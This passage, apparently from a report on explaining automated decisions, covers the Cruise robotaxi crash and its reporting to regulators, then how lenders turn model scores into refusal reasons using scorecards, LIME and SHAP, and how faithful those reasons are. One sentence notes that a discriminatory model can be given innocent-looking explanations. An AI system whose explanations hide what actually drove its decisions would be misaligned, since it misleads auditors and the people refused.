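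Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began meeting officials. They planned to show the full video without explaining it. Internet problems interrupted the video in some meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator.

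A law firm that investigated for Cruise blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deal with federal prosecutors that deferred prosecution. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. Losing permission to operate was far more serious than these penalties, which totaled about $2.1 million. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

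Cruise was penalized for leaving out what the car did. It could have satisfied the reporting rules by describing the dragging accurately, even without knowing why the software made the car pull over.

Since June 2025, the US federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, has given companies five days to report serious crashes involving automated driving systems, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian. Previously, a first report was due within a day. Companies must provide facts such as the location, speed and damage, along with a written account of the crash. They may claim that this account is confidential business information, and some do, so the public may learn little more than that a crash happened.

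NHTSA needs periodic approval to keep collecting these reports. In March 2026 it asked to continue for three more years with "streamlined" requirements (NHTSA, 2026), and a later NHTSA notice reported fourteen public comments on the plan. Under the UN rules, companies would have to send prompt notice of critical events, follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and safety data every year, according to Sandhu and colleagues. With 30 days, engineers have a much better chance of including a cause. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation worries that US companies would have to report the same crash twice, and wants NHTSA to combine the two systems if it adopts the UN rules.

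Eight years after the Tempe crash, the United States still has no federal requirement to record the relevant data, so investigators depend on whatever the company decided to keep. The NTSB (2026) listed this gap among the safety problems it found after two fatal crashes involving hands-free systems that a human must supervise. It draws the same lesson from its investigations more generally in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. NHTSA is preparing guidance that may cover data recording and safety cases, but companies will not have to follow it.

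### What an injured person can find out

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses some of these failures. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised self-driving car behaves, and the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for most offences that arise from how the car drives itself. That should prevent many moral crumple zones, though not Vasquez's, because she was supervising a test. The Act also makes it a crime for the responsible company to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, with a more serious offence if someone dies or is seriously injured. Special inspectors will investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to establish blame. Most of this depends on further regulations, and the government has planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

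The Act does not give an injured pedestrian a right to reasons, but the pedestrian may not need them to get compensation. Under a separate law of 2018, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This leaves any argument about the software to the companies. It is an advantage over credit law, in which an applicant who cannot identify the error usually gets nothing. But it also means that the victim may be compensated without ever learning what caused the accident.

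In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive comes closer to a right to an explanation. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026, including software. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can require that evidence to be easy to understand. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective until the manufacturer proves otherwise. Courts can also presume a defect when one seems likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. A manufacturer that cannot explain its black-box model may therefore find it harder to defend itself. However, the victim still has to sue, and the court has to protect trade secrets.

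In the United States, a lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal records, but many claims end before that happens. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death, and Cruise settled with the woman its car dragged. Herzberg's relatives could read about the software only because federal investigators took up the case, which they do for very few road crashes.

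### Proposals for fuller records and a duty to explain

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued for a more ambitious recorder, an "ethical black box" that every robot and autonomous system should carry. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the system's internal state. They considered it essential for finding out how and why a robot had caused an accident. Such a recorder would be much less useful without independent investigators like those in aviation, who know how to read the recorders and publish what they find.

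SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2020) recommends that driverless vehicles collect 39 kinds of data. Fourteen are specific to such vehicles, and the other 25 are taken or adapted from existing standards. This voluntary industry list is narrower than the ethical black box, which is meant to preserve enough of the system's workings to explain a decision.

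IEEE 7001, a transparency standard, could help a regulator specify how much transparency is enough. Winfield and colleagues described a draft in 2021, and the final version, published in 2022, defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each group of people who might need information. A regulator could require a high level for crash investigators and a lower one for passengers. The standard is voluntary, and the regulator would still have to choose the levels.

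An expert group advising the European Commission called for more than recording in its 2020 report on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. It recommended a duty to explain as part of holding companies accountable for how their vehicles behave. It also wanted people to be able to get factual, intelligible explanations, directly or through a representative, particularly when a vehicle's decision had harmed them. The Commission did not make this a general legal right, and under Regulation No. 185 most of the explaining takes place between manufacturers and authorities.

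Such an explanation can be short and need not reveal any code. Uber could have written to Herzberg's family: "Our car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it did not recognise the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited a second before slowing, because we had programmed it to allow for false alarms." The family could have understood this without an expert, and asked Uber why it had thought the delay was safe. The NTSB took 20 months to publish its full findings, so a legal duty to explain would need to let companies give a provisional account early and correct it later. Someone with access to the logs would also need to check that the account was true.

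## How does a lender turn a model's score into reasons?

US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, but lets them choose how to find those reasons. When a model makes the decision, software usually compares the applicant with a reference case, such as another applicant or an average. It divides the difference between their scores among the model's inputs and ranks the inputs by their shares. It then looks up a standard phrase, which lenders call a reason code, for each top-ranked input. The refusal letter usually lists no more than four of these, as the official commentary on Regulation B advises.

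The lender must first identify which part of its process refused the applicant. Under the commentary, which the Federal Reserve reproduces, an applicant who fails the scoring stage must get reasons that come from the score. If the applicant passes that stage but a loan officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a middle band and a person then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and that person's review. Some lenders also refuse applicants automatically because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, and must then give that fact as the reason.

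### Points lost on a scorecard

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) describes how developers set the points on a traditional scorecard. The developer divides each characteristic, such as length of credit history, into bands, such as under two years, and calculates a "weight of evidence" for each band. To do this, the developer divides the percentage of past defaulters who fall in the band by the percentage of non-defaulters who do, then takes the natural logarithm. If 20% of defaulters had a credit history of under two years but only 10% of the people who repaid did, the weight is the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The developer then multiplies the weight by a coefficient that allows for the other characteristics to get the band's contribution to the score.

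Bands can produce odd results at their edges. Someone with a 23-month history may lose points that someone with a 24-month history keeps. Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo argue in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) that a lender cannot sensibly explain such a jump to an applicant.

Scorecards make the reasons easy to find because the points for each factor do not depend on the others. Using 85% of available credit lowers the score by the same number of points whether the applicant has a spotless fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent missed payments. The lender only has to decide what to measure the lost points against, and the commentary describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark.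 The other uses the average among all applicants.

The two methods can produce different letters. Suppose a scorecard has three characteristics and a pass mark of 60, and an applicant scores 45.

| Characteristic | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of debt | 15 | 25 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 15 | 16 |
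| Payment record | 20 | 22 | 35 |
| Total | 45 | 62 | 73 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost the most points on debt (10) and the fewest on payment record (2). Compared with all applicants, the applicant lost the most points on payment record (15). The commentary allows either result, and any other method with results substantially similar to one of these.

The CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, a blog post the agency has since archived and labelled incomplete, pointed out that these example methods date from 1982 and that it may be unclear how they apply to AI models. They are difficult to apply even to much simpler models. Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, but the invented lender takes off 15 points for high debts, 5 for a short history and another 20 when the two occur together. To rank the two reasons, the lender needs a way to divide the last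 20 points between them.

### LIME: a simple model around one applicant

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced the LIME method in 2016. LIME creates many altered versions of the applicant's data, runs them through the model, and gives more weight to those most like the real applicant's. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation.

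The invented lender has four kinds of applicant. If all four are weighted equally, the best linear fit subtracts 25 points for high debts and 15 for a short credit history. Its scores are slightly wrong for every applicant, and the refused applicant gets 45 points instead of 40.

Suppose that LIME gives almost no weight to the applicant with neither problem, who is least like the refused one. The penalties become 35 and 25. These correctly show how much the refused applicant would gain by fixing either problem alone, since the score would rise from 40 to 75 or 65. But together they imply that fixing both would add 60 points, when it would add only 40. The penalties therefore depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses.

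Nair and colleagues rejected LIME for explaining refusals when the declined applicant is very different from the approved applicant used for comparison, because a linear model that fits well around the declined applicant may be badly wrong about the approved one.

### SHAP and the Shapley calculation

The Wells Fargo researchers instead used a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In this case, the members are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and the reference case's score. The calculation starts with the reference case and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each switch. Because these changes depend on the order of the switches, the calculation averages each input's changes over every possible order.

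Take an applicant with neither problem, who scores 80, as the reference case. There are two possible orders:

- **Debts first.** High debts lower the score from 80 to 65, a change of −15. The short history then lowers it from 65 to 40, a change of −25.
- **History first.** The short history lowers the score from 80 to 75, a change of −5. High debts then lower it from 75 to 40, a change of −35.

The share for high debts is the average of −15 and −35, which is −25. The share for the short history is the average of −25 and −5, which is −15. The two shares add up to −40, the whole difference between the applicants' scores.

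For any number of inputs, the formula is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here φₖ is the share of input k, and n is the number of inputs. S is a set of inputs other than k that have already switched to the applicant's values, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. Σ means adding up the results for every possible S, including the empty set. v(S) is the score once the inputs in S have switched, and v(S ∪ {k}) is the score once k has switched too. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every smaller whole number down to 1, so 3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before k. With two inputs it is always one half, which is why the example needed only simple averages.

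Researchers call this version, which uses a single reference case, Baseline Shapley. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses the same formula but defines v(S) as the model's average output among people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in S. It therefore compares the applicant with the average person in a population that the lender still has to choose.

Baseline Shapley runs the model once for each possible set of inputs, so each extra input doubles the number of runs. Ten inputs take 1,024 runs, and twenty, which Nair and colleagues consider about the practical limit, take over a million. Models with more inputs need approximations or shortcuts, such as a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees.

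### Which methods companies use

SHAP is now common in finance. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) surveyed 118 firms and found that 81% of those using AI had some method for explaining it. The most popular methods were feature importance (72%) and SHAP (64%), and over half of firms used at least three methods. Feature importance ranks the inputs for a model as a whole, so it can't supply the reasons for one refusal. The survey covers uses from fraud detection to IT, and it doesn't show which methods lenders use to write refusal letters.

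Public information about US refusal letters is less complete. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) mentions tools from Upstart, Fiddler and H2O.ai, but finds that these companies describe their procedures in less detail than the Wells Fargo researchers did. Wells Fargo later filed a patent application for its procedure, though this does not show that the bank uses it on its own customers.

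### Choosing the reference case

The shares of −25 and −15 depend on comparing the refused applicant with someone who has neither problem. Suppose the lender instead compares them with an approved applicant who has the same short history and scores 75. Switching the history then changes nothing, and switching the debts lowers the score from 75 to 40, whichever input is switched first. High debts therefore get −35 and the short history gets 0.

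| Reference case | Score | Share of high debts | Share of short history | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 80 | −25 | −15 | Debts and history |
| Short history only | 75 | −35 | 0 | Debts |
| High debts only | 65 | 0 | −25 | History |

With the second reference case, the letter no longer lists history as a reason, even though a longer history would have been enough to get the loan. With the third, the letter no longer lists debts. The formula, the applicant and the arithmetic are the same each time, and every set of shares adds up to the full difference in score.

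Nair and colleagues say their method works with any reference case, and list several options. Lenders commonly use a profile with the best or nearly the best value for every input. They could instead use median values, or the smallest change that would have led to approval. The last option would give each applicant a different reference case, which could be hard to justify to customers who compare letters.

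*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* favours a reference case close to the approval threshold, because the letter should explain why the lender refused the application, not why the application fell short of excellent. A demonstration by Nair and colleagues shows how much the choice of reference case can matter. Their simulated lender refused anyone with more than a 25% chance of default. One refused applicant had a 29% chance, while the reference profile had a 1.6% chance. Most of the difference that the method divided up was therefore below the 25% limit and did not explain the refusal.

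A reference case near the pass mark is a sensible default, but the choice is still partly arbitrary. At the invented lender, the approved applicant closest to the pass mark is the one with high debts only, so a letter based on that comparison never mentions debts. Averaging over many people who narrowly passed would be less arbitrary, but the lender would still have to decide which people to include.

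Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit records to test how the choice of comparison group affects the reasons given. They compared each refused applicant with 50 narrowly approved applicants, first chosen at random and then chosen as the 50 the model treated as most similar to that applicant. Switching between the two groups changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the same group but replacing the model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed it for only about 7%. In this test, the choice of comparison group affected the leading reason far more than the model's errors did.

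One of Sudjianto and Burakov's applicants had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the credit available on cards and similar accounts. People in the random group also used 53% on average, so card borrowing contributed almost nothing and late payments were the leading reason. In the similar group, everyone had paid late at some point, but average card use was only 27%, so card borrowing became the leading reason. They picked this applicant because the change was unusually large.

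### Inputs that overlap

Credit records often contain several measures of nearly the same thing, such as the number of overdue accounts and the amount overdue. Changing these correlated inputs one at a time can create combinations that almost never occur, such as four overdue accounts with an overdue amount of zero. The model was trained on few such cases, if any, so its scores for them are unreliable.

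SHAP's original definition avoids this problem because it averages over people who actually occur in the population, but it can give a share to an input the model doesn't use. Suppose all of the invented lender's applicants with high debts rent their homes, and nobody else does. The formula doesn't use renting, but knowing that someone rents reveals as much about their score as knowing that they have high debts, so SHAP gives the two facts equal shares. A letter that cited renting would break the rule that reasons must relate only to factors the lender actually scored. Versions of SHAP that fill in the missing inputs without regard to correlation would correctly give renting no share, but they bring back the unrealistic applicants.

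Nair and colleagues deal with overlap by switching correlated inputs as a group. For one refused applicant in their simulated data, three measures of overdue payments had shares of 31%, 29% and 17%, and the age of the credit history had 26%. A letter listing the top four reasons would have listed overdue payments three times. After grouping, overdue payments had 76% and credit age 30%, with small contributions in the applicant's favour offsetting the extra 6%.

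Grouping related inputs into one reason makes the letter clearer, but it also gives the lender some control over which reason comes first. Two related inputs that each lower the score by 6 points would rank below a single input that lowers it by 10, but they could rank above it if grouped.

### From shares to a letter

Ranking reasons by their Shapley shares can also leave out one that matters a great deal to the applicant. In an example from *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a short history and heavy card use add 4 units of risk only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation assigns 2 units each to the history and the card use, so a letter with two reasons cites missed payments and inquiries. But fixing either the history or the card use would remove all 4 units, more than fixing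 either problem cited in the letter. If the card use figure was a mistake in the credit report, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking each input by how much changing it alone would improve the score is also an incomplete solution. If the model applies a penalty when either of two inputs is poor, and both are, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place. Neither input would then be listed as a reason.

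The lender still has to put the top reasons into words. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* notes that the lender may have to write its own reasons for newer kinds of data, such as the money flowing through an applicant's bank account. Grouped inputs leave the lender more choice. Sudjianto and Burakov treat card balance, credit limit and the percentage of credit used as one group, because any two determine the third. A large share for the group does not show whether the letter should say that the balance is too high or that the limit is too low.

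A lender doesn't have to explain in its letter how a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter can mislead even when the calculation is correct. The simulated applicant with the overdue account had held credit for more than 24 years. In the comparison with the random group, that long history was the second-largest factor against the applicant, because Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately made heavy card use less risky among newer borrowers. A letter citing "length of credit history" would be accurate, but almost anyone who received it would think that 24 years was too short.

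Nair and colleagues recommend restricting models so that inputs like this can affect predicted risk only in the direction experts expect. A longer history could then never count against anyone, and this reason would not have appeared. But the lender would have had to ignore a pattern that was real in this simulation.

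## Do the stated reasons match what the model did?

Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored. A lender with a scorecard can check this by reading off the points, but a lender whose model has hundreds of inputs has to test its explanations indirectly. Researchers have developed three main tests: changing the inputs that an explanation names, scrambling the model, and building a model whose reasons they already know. Each test catches some unfaithful explanations but can also give the wrong result.

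### Changing the inputs

The simplest test is to change an input named in the explanation and rerun the model. The invented lender's false letter gave low income as the reason. Raising the applicant's income leaves the score at 40, so that letter fails the test. Removing the high debts raises the score to 75, so a letter that cites debts passes.

A good explanation can also fail the test. If two problems trigger the same penalty, fixing only one may leave the penalty in place. Another reason is that changing overlapping inputs one at a time creates unrealistic applicants.

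A variant called Remove and Retrain avoids unrealistic applicants by retraining the model without the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. If accuracy barely falls, that is supposed to show that the ranking was wrong. But a model retrained without the amount overdue can use the number of overdue accounts instead, so accuracy may barely fall even if the original model relied heavily on the amount. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that people who need explanations often have no access to the underlying model, so they cannot retrain it.

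### Scrambling the model

An explanation of what a model learned should change if the model's learned settings are erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* on methods that explain image-recognition networks by highlighting the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. They replaced a network's learned settings with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures, trained a network to memorise the wrong labels, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

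Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM highlighted almost the same parts of a picture of a bird however much of the network the researchers had scrambled. GradCAM passed the test, as did plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The bird's shape was still visible after scrambling, so someone judging by eye could easily have thought that nothing had changed, but the pixels that counted for and against the network's answer no longer matched the original explanation.

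Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. Its output closely resembled some of the explanations. An engineer who asks why a driverless car braked might receive a camera image with a cyclist highlighted, but the highlighting could reflect only the cyclist's outline and not the car's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same two tests to models that locate objects in pictures, which are closer to a car's perception software.

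Passing these tests proves little, since a method that highlighted random pixels for each new network would also pass. Failing them may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed when the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. When a picture contains a single object, any method may have little else to highlight.

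### Models with known reasons

Researchers can also write the model themselves and check whether an explanation method recovers the model's reasons. The invented lender is an example, since anyone can compare an explanation with the lender's formula. But a method that does well on a simple formula may do badly on a real model, whose true reasons nobody knows.

Knowing a model's formula may not be enough to determine the correct explanation of its decision. The Shapley calculation divided the invented lender's refusal between debts and history in three different ways, depending on the reference case, and all three were consistent with the formula. A test with known reasons can show that the model ignores an input, such as income, but it cannot determine how much of the extra 20-point penalty is due to debts unless someone first decides how to divide the penalty between inputs.

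### When methods disagree

Data scientists have no decisive test of whether an explanation is correct, so they often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial where, according to one method, a bankruptcy had pushed the prediction towards denial, while according to another it had pushed the prediction towards approval.

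The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One contained 20 facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants. The methods' explanations generally differed more for these applicants than for criminal defendants in a dataset with only seven facts each, perhaps because 20 inputs can be ranked in many more ways than seven. On both datasets, the explanations differed at least as much for a neural network as for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model that lenders have long used.

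Disagreement between the methods doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, because they may measure different things. For the refused applicant in the invented lender example, the Shapley shares divided the gap between this applicant and one with neither problem, while the narrowly fitted LIME model showed the gain from fixing each problem alone.

A data scientist who has to pick one explanation needs to know which question it answers, but few seem to choose on that basis. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition, which makes an explanation plausible but is poor evidence that it is faithful. Fourteen participants had met such disagreements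 in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Lenders would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about why the model made a decision.

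### Tests on credit models

The most relevant evidence on lending comes from a study that FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research group, first published with Stanford researchers in April 2022. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports the updated results. The team trained models on real US credit records from 2009 to 2017 and selected 3,000 applicants with a predicted default risk above 10%, the study's threshold for refusal. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools each named four inputs as the main reasons for each refusal.

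The first test compared the refused applicant with another who closely matched them on those four inputs. If the four inputs caused the refusal, the model should usually refuse the second applicant too. The table shows how often it approved the second applicant, so lower figures are better. The complex models were a neural network and a set of decision trees, both with hundreds of inputs, and the simple model was a logistic regression.

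| How the four inputs were chosen | Lookalikes approved, complex models | Lookalikes approved, simple model |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, counting only inputs that raised the risk | 4% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% |
| At random | 33% | 27% |

On the complex models, LIME did only slightly better than picking inputs at random. SHAP's results depended on how each company used it, and the worst SHAP tool let through 24% of lookalikes. Some tools ranked inputs by the size of their SHAP share, ignoring whether it counted for or against the applicant, so they could list something in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal.

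The second test changed the four named inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible. For the best group of SHAP tools, this lowered the predicted risk on the complex models by about 4 percentage points on average, while changing four random inputs made almost no difference. But even with the most successful tool, changing the four inputs brought only 15% of refused applicants below the threshold. Many refused applicants were far above it, and each input has a small effect in a model with hundreds of them. Four stated reasons can therefore be faithful to the model but account for only a modest part of a refusal.

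Blattner and Spiess also measured how much the tools agreed. On the complex models, two tools from the best group shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons, compared with 2.4 on the simple model. Sorting the inputs into families such as "loan balance" raised the average for complex models to about 2.3. This is encouraging for refusal letters, which usually name broad factors.

The reasons varied much more between models. The two complex models were about equally accurate, but only 30% of their reasons matched for the same applicant and the same kind of SHAP tool. Someone who applied to two lenders with the same credit record could therefore receive two mostly different lists of reasons, and each might accurately reflect the model that lender used.

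These results compare tools with one another and with random choice, but they do not show how often a tool found the true reasons, because nobody knew what those were. The lookalike test is also lenient when inputs overlap. An applicant who matches on the number of overdue accounts will probably also match on the amount overdue, so a tool could name the wrong one and still pass. The company that supplied the data hid the names of some inputs, so the team could not test the final step of turning inputs into the words of a letter.

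### Retraining and rerunning

Lenders retrain their models from time to time, and training usually involves some randomness. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) tested how this randomness affects the reasons given for a refusal. They simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated measures of income, such as salary, bonus and commission, and three unrelated facts, and trained 25 models of the same type. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason depended on which model was used.

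That figure probably overstates the problem in actual letters. It does not measure how evenly the models split, so some of these applicants may have had 24 models in agreement and one exception. The most common switch was between salary and bonus, both of which a letter would probably call "income".

Real loan data gave mixed results. Caraker and colleagues examined 32,581 loans from the online lender Lending Club and found three pairs of correlated inputs, but retraining did not reliably change which input in a pair ranked higher. For example, age and length of credit history were strongly correlated, but age had about three times as much influence, so it always ranked higher. In the German data, the type of job an applicant had and whether they owned a telephone swapped ranks in 40% of comparisons. Reasons become unstable when two correlated inputs have about equal influence.

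The researchers proved that no ranking method can avoid this problem entirely, and verified the proof with the proof-checking program Lean. They wanted a ranking to be faithful to the model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of inputs in order without ties. Suppose salary and bonus are so similar that one training run produces a model that relies more on salary, and another produces an equally good model that relies more on bonus. A faithful ranking must put salary first for one model and bonus first for the other, so it changes after retraining. A ranking that stays the same must either be unfaithful to one of the models or leave salary and bonus tied.

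Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the shares over at least 25 models and reporting ties where the order is unclear. In their simulation, this gave every refused applicant a stable top reason. They consider the averaged ranking defensible for US refusal notices, but this is doubtful if a single model made the decision. The law requires the stated reasons to reflect what the lender actually scored, and the lender did not use the other models to refuse the applicant. The average would be a better explanation if the lender also based each loan decision on the models' average score.

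Reasons can also change when a lender reruns the explanation method on the same model, because many versions of SHAP save time by working from a random sample. Caraker and colleagues ran one such version 20 times on a single neural network trained on medical data and compared how it ranked the inputs overall. About 11% of pairs of inputs changed places noticeably often, and a sample four times as large cut this to 4%. When they trained 20 separate networks instead, 87% of pairs changed places that often. A lender can therefore fix most of the rerunning problem by spending more computing time on a larger sample, but that will not remove differences between models.

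### What the shares cannot reveal

Even a perfectly computed attribution may not answer the question someone has. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studied methods that, like SHAP, are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the whole difference between the applicant's score and the reference. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input gets the share it would get on its own.

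Suppose an applicant earns $40,000 and the reference case earns $80,000. Two models use only income, and both give the applicant 50 points and the reference case 70, so income's share is −20 in both. In the first model, the score rises steadily with income. In the second, it falls between $40,000 and $45,000 and then climbs to 70 at $80,000. A small pay rise would raise the applicant's score under the first model and lower it under the second, but income's share doesn't show this difference.

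The theorem generalises this example to any rule that uses only an input's share to guess whether the score would rise or fall if the input increased slightly. The rule's worst success rate on models where the score rises and its worst success rate on models where it falls cannot add up to more than 100%, which is what tossing a coin achieves. The same limit applies to guessing whether the model responds to an input at all.

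The theorem assumes that at least some of the reference cases lie outside the small range around the applicant that the question concerns. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further away, as neural networks are. Scorecards that only add up points don't have this flexibility. A model doesn't have it either if the lender has ensured that higher income can never lower the score, because the direction of income's effect is then known in advance.

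This result covers the worst case and doesn't show how well SHAP works on the models lenders build, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and on simple tables of data LIME could do better. In the credit study, however, SHAP clearly beat LIME. The results may differ because the credit study tested only the four inputs each tool ranked as most important, while Bilodeau and colleagues tested small changes to inputs of every rank. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out.

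A second criticism is that Shapley values can rank inputs misleadingly. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call an input relevant to a decision if it belongs to some minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision. They give a small decision tree in which an irrelevant input gets a larger Shapley share than relevant ones.

In another invented example, a lender approves only people who have never been bankrupt and have at least one of a steady job, a guarantor or collateral. It refuses an applicant who has never been bankrupt but has none of the three. The clean record is irrelevant to this refusal because the lender refuses anyone who lacks all three.

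Suppose the reference population contains all 16 possible kinds of applicant in equal numbers. The lender approves 7 of the 16, or about 44%. The Shapley calculation divides the gap between 44% and this applicant's 0% chance of approval among the four facts. It gives the clean record +27 percentage points and each of the three missing items −23, so the largest share goes to the one fact that had nothing to do with the refusal. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can occur in yes-or-no models with arbitrarily many inputs.

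Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the arithmetic is correct but was applied to the wrong question. The calculation measures how each fact moves the applicant away from the average, and in a population where half the people have been bankrupt, a clean record helps. If only 2% had been bankrupt, the clean record's share would fall to about 1 point, while each missing item would get −29. If the lender compared the applicant with one approved person, who must also have a clean record, the clean record's share would be zero. In any case, a refusal letter should leave out facts that counted in the applicant's favour.

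This reply deals with the example but not with every case. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant input can get a share of exactly zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero share, and leaving out favourable facts would not bring the relevant input back. The reply also puts more responsibility on the lender. If the shares are only as good as the question and the reference case, the lender has to explain why that comparison was the right one for a refused applicant, not just say that it used Shapley values.

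### What auditors can rely on

The errors described so far were unintentional, but research that Krishna and colleagues cite shows that someone can also give a discriminatory model explanations that look innocent. An auditor who sees only a company's explanations therefore cannot rule out discrimination. The auditor needs to choose test cases, run them through the model that actually makes the decisions, and compare the results for different groups. New York's regulator compared results between groups in the Apple Card investigation.

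Explanations that accurately describe a model can also mislead auditors. Suppose an auditor suspects that a lender's model uses postcode as a proxy for race, and checks whether postcode ranks above income in importance. Caraker and colleagues show that if the two are strongly correlated and about equally important, their ranking can depend on random choices made in training. The auditor might therefore condemn one model and clear another that approves nearly the same people.

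The International Association of Insurance Supervisors has issued guidance that partly accounts for these limits. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise it, insurers could use complex models only with tools such as Shapley values or LIME, and could consider simpler models where the risks are high or the tools have limitations.

An auditor with access to the model could check refusal letters by taking a sample of refused applicants, changing the inputs that each letter cites, separately and together, and seeing whether the score moves. This would catch a letter that cites income when the model has no income input. To find out whether the lender left out a more important reason, the auditor would also need to change inputs that the letter does not mention.

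## Can an explanation tell applicants how to succeed, and should it?

An auditor can test a refusal letter by changing an applicant's inputs and rerunning the model. A lender can use the same experiment to produce advice, by searching for a change that would have turned the refusal into an approval. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that companies give this kind of counterfactual explanation for all automated decisions. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough to get the loan. The explanation doesn't require the company to describe how its model works or the applicant to understand it.

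Such advice could help people plan, but it often fails in practice. Lenders also have reasons for withholding it, some better than others.

### Searching for the nearest approval

The invented lender has only three other kinds of applicant to check, so it can quickly find that lower debts or a longer credit history would each have been enough for approval. A model with hundreds of inputs has far too many combinations to check this way, so Wachter and colleagues use software to look for a small change that reaches the target score. The software solves

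min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real inputs, x′ is the altered inputs, f(x′) is the model's score for those altered inputs, and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term penalizes missing that score. The second, d(x, x′), measures how far the altered inputs are from the real ones. The software finds the x′ with the lowest total, then increases the weight λ and searches again until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

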